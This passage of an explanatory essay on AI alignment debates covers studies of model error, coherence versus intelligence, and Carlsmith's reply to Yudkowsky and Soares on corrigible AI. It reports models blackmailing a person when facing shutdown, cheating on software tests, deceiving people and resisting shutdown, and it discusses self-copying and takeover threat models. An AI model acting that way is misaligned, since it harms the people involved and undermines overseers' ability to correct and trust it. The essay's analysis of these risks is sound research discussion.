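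In another experiment, shown in the last row of the table, Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same, so the remaining mistakes were more systematic. This is one of the cleaner capability gains in AI research, because the model doesn't change. The result fits the pessimists' view that extra resources remove an agent's random errors but not the flaws in its aim. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent in the real world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo its actions and start again.

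Hägele and colleagues also trained models of various sizes to copy the steps of a simple optimizer, a program that moves downhill on a mathematical surface until it reaches the bottom. As the models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. RobertM replies that the small models missed the bottom because they lacked skill, and that the result is therefore not evidence about a capable model with a wrong goal.

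Hägele and colleagues also argue that optimizers of a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small share of all systems that change over time, so developers shouldn't expect to build one without considerable effort. RobertM answers, with help from Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, and developers produced those by training for them. AI companies are now working hard to build agents that pursue difficult goals over long periods.

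All the main measurements used tasks with a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect the opposite pattern when the reward is wrong. More capable models would then become better at pursuing the wrong objective, as happened when Gao and colleagues optimized against imperfect reward models, and bias would make up most of the error. So the study provides little evidence about the case that worries pessimists most.

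### More capable and less organized

*The Hot Mess of AI* includes an older survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. RobertM thinks the survey is worthless as evidence about danger, because coherence in this sense is unrelated to how much harm something can do.

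One of RobertM's readers thought the survey respondents had noticed something real. Google can do far more now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but its parts work together less well. A person who takes up acrobatics gains a skill without necessarily fitting it into the rest of their life. Nearly all of the few things an infant does help it get fed and rested, but it is hard to name one purpose that all of an adult's projects serve. The reader saw no reason why later projects must contribute to earlier ones.

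The optimists also have an argument that doesn't rely on satiation. People who gain new abilities can do things they had never considered, and they can become interested in those things faster than they organize their interests into a single plan. A mathematician has more to care about than a child who can only count. But the reader didn't find this reassuring about AI, and expected even a badly organized superintelligence to be a disaster. People don't need to organize their interests into a single plan to destroy an anthill. They only have to want the land for something and not care much about ants.

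### Cheating under pressure

A model's restraint can also depend on its internal state. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic found that patterns of activity corresponding to desperation helped to cause two kinds of behaviour. In one scenario, a model facing shutdown blackmailed a person. In other cases, a model repeatedly failed software tests and then devised a way to cheat.

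So the same model may be restrained in one state and ruthless in another, which fits the optimists' view that motives depend on context. This is not very reassuring, because models are most likely to fail repeatedly on the hardest tasks, which are the ones people will most want capable models to do. But cheating on a test is extreme only in its method, and doesn't show that the model has one goal it would pursue above everything else in the long run.

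### Does safety require goals fit for extreme optimization?

Joe Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (November 2025) used evidence of this kind to answer Yudkowsky and Soares. He summarizes their book's central argument as follows. Training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards. An AI with such drives will most want a world that people would find worthless. A superintelligence could take over and get what it most wants. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, the result will be a world without value.

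Carlsmith accepts much of this. He grants that current methods would produce AIs whose motives are not exactly right, and that little of value would remain if such an AI pursued long-term goals with enormous power. He replies that developers only need an AI that follows instructions safely, not one whose goals people would be happy to see optimized so hard.

Yudkowsky calls an AI a sovereign if it wants exactly what people would want on ideal reflection, so that it could safely run the universe without accepting correction. He calls an AI corrigible if it doesn't want exactly what people want but still doesn't kill them or take over. Carlsmith thinks a corrigible AI can have much odder motives than a sovereign and still be safe.

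The motives that matter most for an AI's safety apply to its actions rather than to distant outcomes. Suppose an AI has a chance to copy itself to a computer its developers don't control. If it cares only about how the future turns out, its decision depends on everything it would do with its freedom, and a small flaw in its goals could have huge effects. If it refuses to do that kind of thing, a flaw in its view of the distant future matters much less. Carlsmith compares this with software that recognizes cats in photographs. The software may use very different features than people do, and someone could design a picture to fool it, but it is still useful if it gets enough ordinary pictures right. Similarly, an AI has to refuse reliably in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, but its reasons for refusing don't have to be human ones.

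Carlsmith also doubts that the motives of AIs will be as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Evolution couldn't make people aim directly at leaving descendants who survive and reproduce, because early humans had no such concept. A language model learns what people mean by honesty and harmlessness early in its training, before it receives most of its rewards, which makes it easier for its motives to form around those ideas. But he notes that a model can understand an idea without caring about it.

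Yudkowsky and Soares agree that developers should aim for corrigible AI first, but they expect the attempt to fail because taking control is useful for almost any goal that differs from what people want. They expect an AI's restraint from taking control, like trained laziness, to fail as the AI becomes more capable.

An AI that refuses to break a particular rule but still wants some distant outcome has a reason to look for a plan that the rule doesn't quite forbid, and a more capable AI would find more such plans. Alignment researchers call this danger the nearest unblocked strategy. Carlsmith recognizes it and wants developers to avoid giving AIs long-term goals of their own, beyond those that safe obedience requires, so that they have no reason to look for such plans.

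The two sides interpret models' past behaviour differently. Carlsmith complains that pessimists count every strange incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many times models behave well in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy. When he wrote, he knew of no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue an alien long-term goal. Models that had deceived people or resisted shutdown had mostly been trying to finish a task, follow a value that people could recognize, or play a character. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that none of these models was able to take over the world, so nobody has seen what a model would do if it were able to.

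Carlsmith points out that people don't fully share one another's values. They resist being killed or brainwashed, much as a pessimist would expect an AI to resist shutdown and retraining, yet they aren't currently trying to kill everyone else. But hardly anyone has ever been powerful enough to really test the comparison. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to rely on it for superintelligent AIs. He considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange minds that are smarter than people to refuse power. If developers have to do so, he hopes they will do it only briefly, with early systems whose work helps make later ones safer.
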